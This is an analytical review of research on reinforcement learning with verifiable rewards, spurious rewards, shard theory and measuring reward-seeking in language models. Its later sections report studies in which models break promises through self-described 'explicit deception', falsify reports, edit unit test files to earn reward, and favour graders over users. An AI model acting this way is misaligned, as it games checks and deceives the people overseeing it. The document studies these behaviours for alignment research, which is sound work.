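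The results do not show that pretraining is responsible for 96 per cent of the trained model's behaviour, because an early choice changes everything that the base model writes after it. The joint solutions were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. With 256 attempts, the joint method solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be chance. The results show that a few well-placed decisions are enough to make one model perform much like another, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues say that they do not prove that RLVR creates reasoning the base model lacks.

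### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a meaningless reward might have part of the same effect. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained copies with different rewards and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

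| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The researchers traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its working as a Python program it cannot run. Before RLVR, about 65 per cent of the model's answers contained such code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to around 90 per cent or more.

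The increase in code reasoning can't account for the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65 to 100 per cent code reasoning would have added only about 11.5 points. Training must have changed something else, such as how well the model carried out either kind of reasoning or how it presented its answers.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, so without a limit the pushes should roughly cancel. With a limit of 20 per cent, clipping stops a token with probability 0.01 from rising past 0.012 or falling past 0.008. It stops a token with probability 0.9 from falling past 0.72 but never stops its rise, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't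 exceed 1. Over many updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that Qwen improved with random rewards while Llama did not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports the main evidence for memorisation. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a benchmark that was not in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The benefit of spurious rewards also mostly disappeared on competition problems written after the models' training data ended.

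Memorisation may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that predictability alone does not improve its answers. It argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third account, in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and stronger models gain more from random rewards, whatever their family. The experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, so the review treats the question as open.

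A later experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), separated the effect of a network's existing weights from the effect of the rollouts it learns from. It used two saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model. One came from the end of main pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens later. Both copies trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, but the outcomes still differed. Differences in rollout quality could not have caused this, so the way a network responds to a reward depends on its existing weights as well as on what it samples.

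### Changing what a model brings to RLVR

The contrast between Qwen and Llama suggests that pretraining affects how a model responds to reward, but the two families differ in many other ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) reports a more direct test.

Researchers first trained several models with GRPO on only eight maths problems. A Llama model came close to its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point its MATH-500 score had risen 10.8 points. A general Qwen model took 170 steps to reach that level of reward, and a maths-specialised Qwen model of the same size and architecture took 302. Both Qwen models gained about 30 points, and the specialised one improved more on competition maths and science questions. The Llama model's written reasoning more often failed to support its answers, which suggests that it was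 memorising the eight problems. Its answers were more diverse than Qwen's, so a lack of variety probably doesn't explain its smaller gain.

The researchers then gave a Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics, and its behaviour under RLVR came to resemble Qwen's. But the model generalised from scarce or unreliable rewards only if it had also learned from examples with the reasoning written out. Examples that gave only the final solutions did not work. The further pretraining increased the benefit of the examples with written-out reasoning.

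This is stronger evidence than a comparison of model families because the researchers changed the model's learning history themselves. It also agrees with shard theory's claim that the path of learning matters more than the architecture. If pretraining counts as part of that path, two networks with the same architecture but different histories should respond differently to the same rewards, as these did, at least in their mathematical skills.

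### Where the updates fall

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, looked for pretraining's influence by counting how many of a model's stored weights changed during RLVR and during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. RLVR left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left less than 20 per cent.

Part of this difference comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format keeps only a few significant digits, so a very small change disappears in rounding. When the researchers increased the size of the updates, most of the apparently untouched weights changed too. They consider the location of the visible changes more informative than how many there are.

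To study where weights change, the researchers compared five RLVR runs that started from the same distilled Qwen model but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they calculated what share of the weights that changed in at least one run had changed in both. In one part of a middle layer, this share averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. That is only about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement, though the researchers call the runs highly consistent.

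In another test, the researchers rewrote the starting network's weights without changing any of its outputs, and the overlap disappeared. This indicates that the layout of the pretrained weights helps determine where training on reward visibly changes them, regardless of the task.

Two runs can change the same weights and still learn different things. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the changes that RLVR made to two models in each layer and found them nearly perpendicular, meaning that their directions had almost nothing in common. This shows that changing the same weights is weak evidence of learning the same thing. It does not show that the runs learned opposite things, because unrelated changes to millions of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular. For shard theory, the location of updates is a reason to take the imitation prior seriously, but an experimenter cannot use it to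 tell whether two models have the same values.

### Evidence that RLVR can add ability

The same comparisons also provide some evidence of new ability. Of the 48 questions the later ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three families of puzzles, the earlier ProRL version stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. Long training on varied tasks can therefore bring some problems within practical reach, even if it puts a larger number out of reach.

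Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a training method to address the problem of the missing first success. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then selected 20 problems just inside or just outside the limit of what it could solve. They trained the model to reproduce a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

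Across five starting models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the method adds a small amount of imitation where reward has nothing to strengthen, so the result shows that reward can build on a few imitated solutions, not that reward alone would have discovered them.

The best evidence that reward can extend ability without a teacher comes from an experiment with fully known pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on computer-generated arithmetic stories. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO using problems from one of several difficulty ranges, and counted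 a solution as correct only if both the answer and the steps were right.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, which matches the results of Yue and colleagues. When the researchers trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The pretrained model had almost never solved these in 128 attempts, so training on problems at the edge of its ability had raised p on harder ones.

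The team also tested how much pretraining exposure to a setting a model needs for reinforcement learning to work there. Half of the GRPO problems used a second story setting that was rare or absent in pretraining. When that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model's arithmetic failed to transfer to it. With 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, although its pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations.

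These experiments reconcile much of the disagreement. RLVR appears to add little on problems that pretraining already covered well, but it can help a model solve problems slightly beyond those. The 1 per cent threshold comes from one kind of arithmetic in a very small model, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere. Shao and colleagues think RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities, but they limit this view to training on the scale of openly published projects, and leading laboratories train much larger models.

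### From problem-solving to values

None of these experiments measured what a model values, and pass@k would be a poor way to do so. One success in 256 attempts shows that a model can solve a problem, but a person who returns one lost wallet in 256 does not value honesty in shard theory's sense, because honesty hardly influences their decisions. Values affect what someone usually does in a given kind of situation, which the single-attempt rate measures more closely.

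For the study of values, making an existing behaviour more common can be an important result, even if the model gains no new ability. Suppose RLVR raised a model's rate of honest answers under pressure from 12 to 96 per cent, the same increase it produced in correct graph colouring. The base model could already answer honestly, but most people would still say that training had changed its values. Shard theory also describes learning as the strengthening of computations that already occur, so the finding that reward mostly amplifies existing behaviour does not count against the theory. Testing the theory is difficult because a test must account for where that behaviour came from.

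The need for a first occurrence also applies to values, because reward cannot strengthen a motive that never influences a rollout. But this requirement will rarely limit values as severely as it limits mathematics. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so p can be tiny, whereas a choice between admitting and hiding a mistake has only a few likely outcomes. Human text shows people acting on nearly every common motive, so many of these motives probably influence a base model's rollouts often enough for reward to select among them.

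The share of code reasoning in Qwen's answers rose during RLVR even when the rewards were random. Value experiments should therefore include a random-reward control: if a model becomes more cautious, or more willing to deceive, during RLVR, the experimenter should train another copy with random rewards and see whether the same change appears before attributing it to the reward schedule.

Contamination can also affect tests of values. A model may have read a well-known moral dilemma many times, together with the answers that people approve of, so its response may reflect memory more than any general disposition. New situations would be a safer test. The numerical findings, however, do not transfer to values. These studies do not show how many examples of honesty a pretraining corpus must contain before reward can strengthen it, or whether a value that RLVR makes rare will reappear within 256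 attempts.

### Human and machine imitation

One could reply that people also start from prediction and imitation. The predictive learning that shard theory assumes in the brain closely resembles pretraining, and young children copy other people. A person's early rewards would then act on a mind that has already learned a good deal of behaviour from other people, so the difference from a reasoning model would be one of degree.

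Byrnes answers that a person copies what she has a motive to copy, while pretraining installs the behaviour directly. A girl may know what her brother is about to say without saying it herself. To say it, she has to send commands to her own muscles, and she needs a motive to do so, such as admiring him, wanting to join in, or having noticed that his words get results. For a language model, predicting the next token and producing it are the same operation. Once the network accurately predicts what an angry customer would write, it will write the same thing in a suitable context, without needing a motive to resemble that customer.

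If the girl's admiration for her brother grew out of earlier rewards, as shard theory would suggest, then those rewards also indirectly explain why she talks like him. Reward doesn't explain a base model's habits in this way, because the model acquired them before it received any reward.

Byrnes's answer is persuasive about the mechanism but less convincing that the contrast is complete. Children pick up the accents and mannerisms of those around them with no obvious purpose. He could attribute this to an inborn drive to copy, or to small, unnoticed social rewards. But if he counts every case of imitation as motivated, his claim becomes very hard to test.

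If the reply is right and people acquire many of their values by copying, without any motive that reward produced, then reasoning models would resemble people more closely than Byrnes thinks. But shard theory would explain less about people, because rewards over a lifetime would not account for those values. The closer resemblance would therefore not make a reasoning model a better test of whether reward builds values.

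### Which claims the imitation prior weakens

The imitation prior most weakens claims that researchers test on a single finished model. If the model's behaviour varied with context, or it preferred doing the task to getting extra reward, that would fit shard theory but would not show that reward, rather than pretraining, had formed the influence behind the behaviour. The model's knowledge of reward also comes from text, which further complicates these tests.

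To test whether developers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule, researchers can start every run from the same base model. This holds the prior constant, but the result may apply only to that model. The coin-toss reward that improved Qwen's scores did little for Llama's or lowered them, and the effect of a reward schedule on values might depend just as much on the base model. Showing that the effect is reliable would require finding it in several base models with different pretraining.

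If two copies of one base model are trained in different orders and end up differing more than repeated runs in the same order do, that supports path dependence. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the shared starting point may have kept the copies similar. That result would count less against shard theory than the same result in networks that began with random weights.

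## Checking whether the model understood reward before it was rewarded

Pretraining gives a model habits and concepts, including the concept of reward. Unlike a baby, a base model can represent being graded before it receives its first reward, because its training data describes exams, performance reviews, unit tests and reinforcement learning. Turner's 2022 argument against expecting learners to seek reward relied partly on their lacking this concept at first, and he has since withdrawn that part for language models. An experimenter should therefore record whether a learner understood reward before receiving any, as well as how much of its behaviour came from pretraining.

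### The argument from the order of learning

The argument has four steps:

- Reward strengthens only the computations that were active shortly before it arrived.
- Early in training, nothing in the learner represents reward, so no thoughts about reward are active.
- Early rewards therefore strengthen thoughts about other things, such as juice or friends, which become the learner's first values.
- By the time the learner discovers that reward exists, those values already guide its choices and give it little motive to pursue reward instead.

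Turner reasoned that reward-seeking could become a learner's main goal only if it took hold early, but that a learner at that stage has no concept of reward on which to base that goal.

This fits children well, because they care about their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. The trash-collecting robot in *Reward is not the optimization target* likewise learns about its reward button only after reward has strengthened its thoughts about trash.

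The last step is the weakest, even for people. The learning rule lets reward strengthen a concept that the learner acquires late. Some adults who try heroin come to value it above friends and work they have cared about for decades. Udell's point that existing values steer people away from heroin applies only to those who have some control over what they experience.

### Why Turner withdrew the argument for language models

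The second step of the argument is false for a language model. Turner had mostly imagined a robot that starts with little knowledge and gets a reward when someone presses a button. He warned in 2022 that pretraining a language model first would change its initial computations "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze". In December 2025, he wrote that he had not fully understood how much these models know when reinforcement learning begins, and that he no longer endorsed this argument against reward-seeking.

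The first step still holds, but it now allows the opposite conclusion. If a model already thinks about its grader in some rollouts, and those thoughts help it earn reward, then reward can strengthen them just as it strengthened the baby's thoughts about juice.

In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and in four of them it considers what the tests will check. Three of those four succeed, and one of the other four does. Because half of the eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages total +2 for the four attempts that consider the tests and −2 for the other four, so training makes the model consider the tests more often. If two attempts of each kind had succeeded, both totals would be zero, and training would give this behavior no net reinforcement.

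| Learner | Concept of reward when the first reward arrives | What early reward can strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| A baby | None | Thoughts about juice, faces and movement |
| A game-playing network with random initial weights | None | Responses to features of the game |
| A reasoning model | Detailed, from human text | Thoughts about the task and about the grader |

Only the baby and the random network meet the original argument's conditions. Besides knowing that a reasoning model has the concept of reward, an experimenter needs to know how strongly its beliefs about the grader influence its choices, and whether that influence grows as rewards accumulate. To measure this, the experimenter must be able to change those beliefs.

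### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluation, or a monitor of a deployed model.

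Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. One model decided to follow the users' preference over the grader's because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a claim as true. They wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each claim. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to copy.

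In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time, and the results were uninformative. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply and adopted the style. A model that aimed to please users could likewise adopt a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

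The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

Grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

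Here f is a feature of the output, such as a list comprehension, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, D is the opposing party, and R is the share of outputs with feature f after training on documents that describe those preferences. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. A negative gap means the model favours the opposing party.

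The team used three coding choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting them stop the program. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, a control that the model had little reason to care about.

### How the grader gap changed during o3's training

The researchers took four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested the finetuned models on 14 coding evaluations, with about 1,800 samples per evaluation for each pair of parties.

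They converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that they could average results from features with very different starting rates. On average across the 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew relative to that of each of the other three parties. In each comparison, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one was 1.000 to three decimal places.

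The comparisons without the grader changed much less. The probability of an increase was 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against EU law and 0.98 for users against EU law. The last figure suggests that training also changed the relative influence of parties other than the grader.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. Ten other evaluations placed the coding in situations that test a model's alignment, such as a chance to disable a monitor. In these, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader gave a probability above 0.95 that the grader had gained influence. Other results were uncertain. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained influence over users was only 0.17. On longer programming exercises, the three grader comparisons gave probabilities from 0.60 to 0.81.

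These probabilities account for the limited number of samples but not for differences between training runs. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy, and all the checkpoints come from one o3 run. As a partial check, the researchers repeated one finetuning condition five times on a smaller model and got rates between 82 and 86 per cent. The five runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier version of the method, so the true variation could be larger.

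### Honesty when the grader prefers it, and when it doesn't

The method also works with choices that matter more than quotation marks. In one test, o3 has to write code with a tool, but it can unlock the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. o3 can either break the promise to complete the task or admit that it can't complete the task. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reverses their preferences.

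The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent credible intervals, calculated from the reported rates, the sample size of about 300 per condition, and the paper's uniform prior.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% (35–46) | 24% (20–29) | 16 points |
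| Late in the run | 87% (83–90) | 9% (6–13) | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though those documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent in the model's thinking, regardless of what the grader rewarded.

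In a second test, the model could avoid harmful consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again changed the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early one's. Two tests are too few to establish that o3's honesty generally depended on its beliefs about the grader, but they show that the effect extends beyond harmless matters of style.

### Checking the measurement on models with known aims

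To check that the method did not detect loyalty to the grader in every model, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. One was trained to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On list comprehensions, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points for the copy trained to please the grader.

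On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing copy still slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had also favoured the grader, and training weakened that preference without reversing it. The researchers think they trained this copy too weakly, which is plausible. But the result also means that changes in a model's grader gap are easier to interpret than the size of any single gap.

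Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had separately trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with RLVR on programming tasks, and both models learned to earn reward by editing the unit test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap rose from 33 points before this training to 86 afterwards, with about 1,000 samples per condition. Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 had.

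A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why a model also writes lists in the style it believes the grader likes. The new documents never mentioned test files. Each model and its original had the same pretraining, so the increase came from what Redwood did afterwards. This comparison is stronger evidence about the cause than the o3 one, but it applies only to training in which cheating earned reward.

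### Could a better memory explain the growth?

A late checkpoint might respond more strongly to the documents just because it recalls them more often. Both the early and late checkpoints could accurately answer direct questions about the documents, but the late one mentioned them more often while working.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model's written reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. However, the filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's samples on each of ten evaluations, and none on several. The remaining samples may be unusual, so this result reduces the concern about memory but doesn't eliminate it.

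Experience of reinforcement learning may also have made claims about graders more believable. A model that has been trained with many automatic graders might readily accept that a grader checks quotation marks but doubt that company executives care about them. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave somewhat lower ratings for every party. They treat this as weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not match how deeply it absorbed a claim.

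A grader is also more closely related to programming than executives or EU law are. The team suggested testing the grader against Python's official style guide but has not done so. A real increase in sensitivity to the grader best explains the results, but the size of that increase is uncertain.

### Does the result meet Turner's criteria?

Turner's forecast concerns something narrower than sensitivity to a grader, and the experiment meets only some of his conditions for proving it wrong.

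| Turner's condition | Closest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A peer-reviewed paper, major laboratory report or credible replication | A paper written jointly by OpenAI and Apollo Research | Yes, as a laboratory report |
| The system chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks | One test in which the late checkpoint usually gave up the task when the grader preferred honesty | No |
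| The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations | The grader gap grew during o3's capability training | Probably |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself | Style changes, broken promises and falsified reports | No |
| For the further prediction about causes: evidence rules out imitation of AI stereotypes | All checkpoints shared the same pretraining | No |

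The 87 per cent figure does not count towards the 70 per cent threshold, because the model in that condition believed that finishing the task would earn reward and so did not have to choose between the two.

The opposite condition, in which the late checkpoint believed that the grader preferred honesty, comes closer. The checkpoint left the task unfinished in about 91 per cent of runs. But this was also the honest option, so a model with some attachment to honesty might have chosen it too. Even without this problem, one test would not count as a diverse set of tasks.

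The reinforcement learning was probably standard, but outsiders can't be sure because they can't inspect everything that o3's developers rewarded. The documents don't count against this, since they changed the model's beliefs about graders without demonstrating reward-seeking.

It is harder to judge whether Redwood's models meet the condition on tampering. Editing the tests that determine the reward could count as interfering with the reward signal, but after finetuning on the documents, the Kimi model edited the tests in only 13 per cent of runs on a task that no honest solution could pass, and the gpt-oss model did so in 2 per cent.

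One reader of Turner's restatement asked why the distinction matters in practice, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. An 87 per cent rate of broken promises is alarming to anyone deciding whether to trust a model, whatever the motive. But the distinction still matters for testing the theory, because Turner predicted that models would not optimize for reward and never predicted that they would ignore their graders.

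### Is the model acting out stories about AI?

Turner calls it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model acts like a stereotypical reward-chasing AI because it has come to see itself as a clever AI. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen this behaviour.

The o3 results rule out the simplest version of this explanation. All four checkpoints had the same pretraining, so if the stories alone had produced the behaviour, the early checkpoint should have been as sensitive to the grader as the late one. Instead, sensitivity grew between checkpoints. That growth could also be explained by a more complex version, in which reinforcement learning made the model better at recognising that it was an AI in training, and so more likely to act on the stereotype.

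The most direct test is to change what the model reads about cheating for reward. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude cheats for reward but did not demonstrate cheating. The models cheated more or less often depending on what the documents claimed. Further training similar to that of a commercial model removed the most severe cheating.

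In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues intervened earlier, varying the amount of text about AI behaviour that models with 6.9 billion weights saw during pretraining. More text about misaligned AI increased the models' misaligned behaviour, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

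Both experiments show that text about AI can change a model's behavior before the model has been rewarded for that behavior. Neither measured a grader gap, so they can't show how much of o3's growing sensitivity depended on such text, or whether the same rewards would have produced that sensitivity in a model that had never read about AI.

Filtering out text about AI would also leave many examples of people trying to please whoever judges them, such as students who guess what an examiner wants and employees who work to a target. A model could learn to please graders from those examples alone. Turner's proposed test, which removes AI-related text, would show whether the model is imitating fictional machines, but the model would still understand grading, so the test would not recreate the baby's situation. To do that, developers would have to remove the concept of being judged, and it is hard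 to see how a model could lose that and still understand ordinary human text.

### Why written reasoning doesn't reveal the motive

In one late-checkpoint transcript from the promise test, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model recalls that the leadership condemns broken commitments, considers whether the grader would pass an honest admission of failure, and notes that the unit tests would fail. It then describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out. The transcript shows that a belief about the grader entered the decision, but not why the grader's verdict mattered to the model.

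The model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues improves on reading the model's reasoning because it shows that beliefs about the grader cause the behaviour, but neither method distinguishes between these two motives.

A model's written reasoning is also incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, they took such actions without mentioning the grader. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of grading, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it.

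Conversely, a model can consider what its grader rewards and still follow the user or act against the grader. Anthropic therefore tested whether Claude Fable 5's internal representation of grading affected what the model did. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so it had some causal role. But the changes were mostly to superficial habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misbehaviour.

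The o3 experiments in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* show that even very long reasoning can reveal little about a model's motive. The late checkpoint worked out a hint about reward that the researchers had written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, and then followed it. That effort shows that the hint mattered to the model. But its reasoning contained so many layers of guessing about what the developers wanted it to think that the reasoning is consistent with almost any motive.

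Even the model's openness about exploiting the hint is ambiguous. One of the researchers argued that a model with hidden long-term plans might also exploit the hint openly if it correctly expected that being caught wouldn't lead to serious retraining.

### Which claims does early knowledge of reward undermine?

A model's prior knowledge of reward most weakens comparisons with how children form their first values. If a future reasoning model met all of Turner's criteria, that would refute his forecast about AI but tell us little about whether a child who has never heard of reward comes to value juice and friends. A closer human comparison would be an adult who starts a job already knowing how the company calculates bonuses.

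If the model understood reward before training, its preferring the task to reward is also more informative. An agent that can't represent reward can't pursue it, so its pursuit of the task is weak evidence that reward-trained agents value things in the world. A reasoning model that understands reward and has a clear opportunity to pursue it, but still prefers the task, provides stronger evidence, though the imitation prior could also explain that preference.

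The model's prior knowledge of reward is much less of a problem for claims about path dependence and context-activated influences. Two copies of one base model share this knowledge, as they share the rest of the imitation prior. The uneven growth of o3's grader gap resembles what shard theory would predict if the model had acquired a shard for pleasing graders that some situations activate more than others. But Højmark and colleagues found that the model recalled the documents less in some environments, which could produce the same pattern.

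A shard that values a grader's approval would expose an ambiguity in shard theory. A grader is part of the model's picture of the world, just as a parent is part of a child's, and shard theorists already accept that children can value parental approval. If valuing a grader's approval counts as valuing something in the world, o3's behaviour fits the thesis that agents mostly value such things, but if it counts as valuing reward, the behaviour is evidence against that thesis. Proponents need to decide how to classify it before the experiment, or the thesis will fit either outcome.

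An increase in reward-seeking during reinforcement learning can still count as evidence if it is measured between stages of the same run, or between a model and its further-trained copy. It counts against the view that RLVR improves skills without changing how a model responds to its grader. It does not favour shard theory over the view that reinforcement learning tends to produce reward-maximisers, because both predict this increase in a model that already thinks about graders and benefits from doing so.

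In the o3 result, the earliest checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning. Measuring the grader gap in the base model would show how much sensitivity existed before the first reward, and a control run with random rewards would show whether the later growth depended on what the rewards favoured.

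## Checking what resets and fixed tasks leave out

A child who comes to like football spends more time where people play it, and so gets more chances to enjoy it. A reasoning model has almost no such influence over its own training. Engineers call that training episodic, and the word covers three separate features.

| Feature | In a typical RLVR run | In a person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The environment returns to its starting state after each attempt | Consequences last: money stays spent, and a friend remembers a broken promise |
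| Fixed tasks | Developers choose the tasks and how often each one appears | Earlier choices partly determine which situations come next |
| Parallel rollouts | The algorithm averages many attempts by the same network into one update | Each event happens once, to someone whom earlier events have already changed |

Each feature can occur without the others. A warehouse robot could do assigned jobs for months without a reset, and a chess program could choose its own practice positions but reset the board before each one. A reset restores only the environment. The model's weights carry over from one update to the next, so a reasoning model accumulates habits during training much as the baby does.

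### What a reset removes

Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain why some people avoid a supermarket's sweets aisle. An agent that weighed sweets, health and leisure on one fixed scale would either buy sweets or not, and would have no reason to take a detour. According to shard theory, the desire for sweets has most influence when sweets are in view. At the door, the shopper's other desires have more influence and favour a route that keeps the sweets out of sight. Economic models in which resisting temptation is unpleasant predict the same detour, so the example does not favour shard theory over those models.

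The detour changes which desires will be active later. Training can reward an action like this only if its benefits arrive before the episode ends. Suppose an agent runs a simulated household, each episode lasts one day, and healthy meals earn reward. Throwing out the sweets in the evening earns nothing, because the cupboard is full again the next morning. If episodes lasted a week, throwing them out on the first evening would make healthy meals more likely on the six remaining days, and reward could strengthen the habit.

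| Behaviour | Can it earn reward when the environment resets? |
|---|---|
| Walking around the sweets aisle | Yes, if the episode covers the whole shopping trip |
| Keeping no sweets at home | Only if the episode is long enough for the empty cupboard to matter |
| Building a circle of friends who share an interest | Only within one episode, because the friends are strangers again after the reset |
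| Refusing a drug for fear of coming to want it | Not through the environment, although the choice can still affect later learning |

The last case is different because a reset doesn't change the weights. A model that understood its training could avoid trying some behaviour so that reward never strengthened it, much like the adult who refuses heroin to protect existing values. Resets therefore remove most ways a model could arrange its future surroundings, but they don't prevent it from influencing what it will learn.

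### Identical learners that choose their own experience

A simple model shows why choosing one's own experience matters for path dependence. Suppose a child finds drawing and football equally rewarding, and each activity starts with a weight of 1. Each time, the child picks an activity with probability proportional to its weight, and that activity's weight then increases by 1.

The first pick is equally likely to go either way. If it is football, the weights become 2 and 1, so the chance of football next time is 2/3. After a second football pick, it is 3/4. The probability that the first three picks are all the same is 2 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), or 1/2, compared with 1/4 for three coin tosses.

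This process is called a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the long-run result. Football's share settles at a fixed value in each run, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. One child in ten ends up choosing football less than 10 per cent of the time, and another one in ten more than 90 per cent. The football shares of two children who start out identical will differ by 33 percentage points on average.

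The early picks matter most, as the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) points out. A child who happens to choose football the first three times has a weight of 4 for football and 1 for the alternative, so football's expected long-run share is 80 per cent.

Now suppose a parent sets a timetable that alternates the two activities. After 100 sessions, each activity has a weight of 51 for every child on the timetable. If the parent tosses a fair coin before each session instead, football's share after 10,000 sessions will usually be within one percentage point of half. Changing only the source of the next experience, while keeping the same learning rule and rewards, removes the large differences between identical learners.

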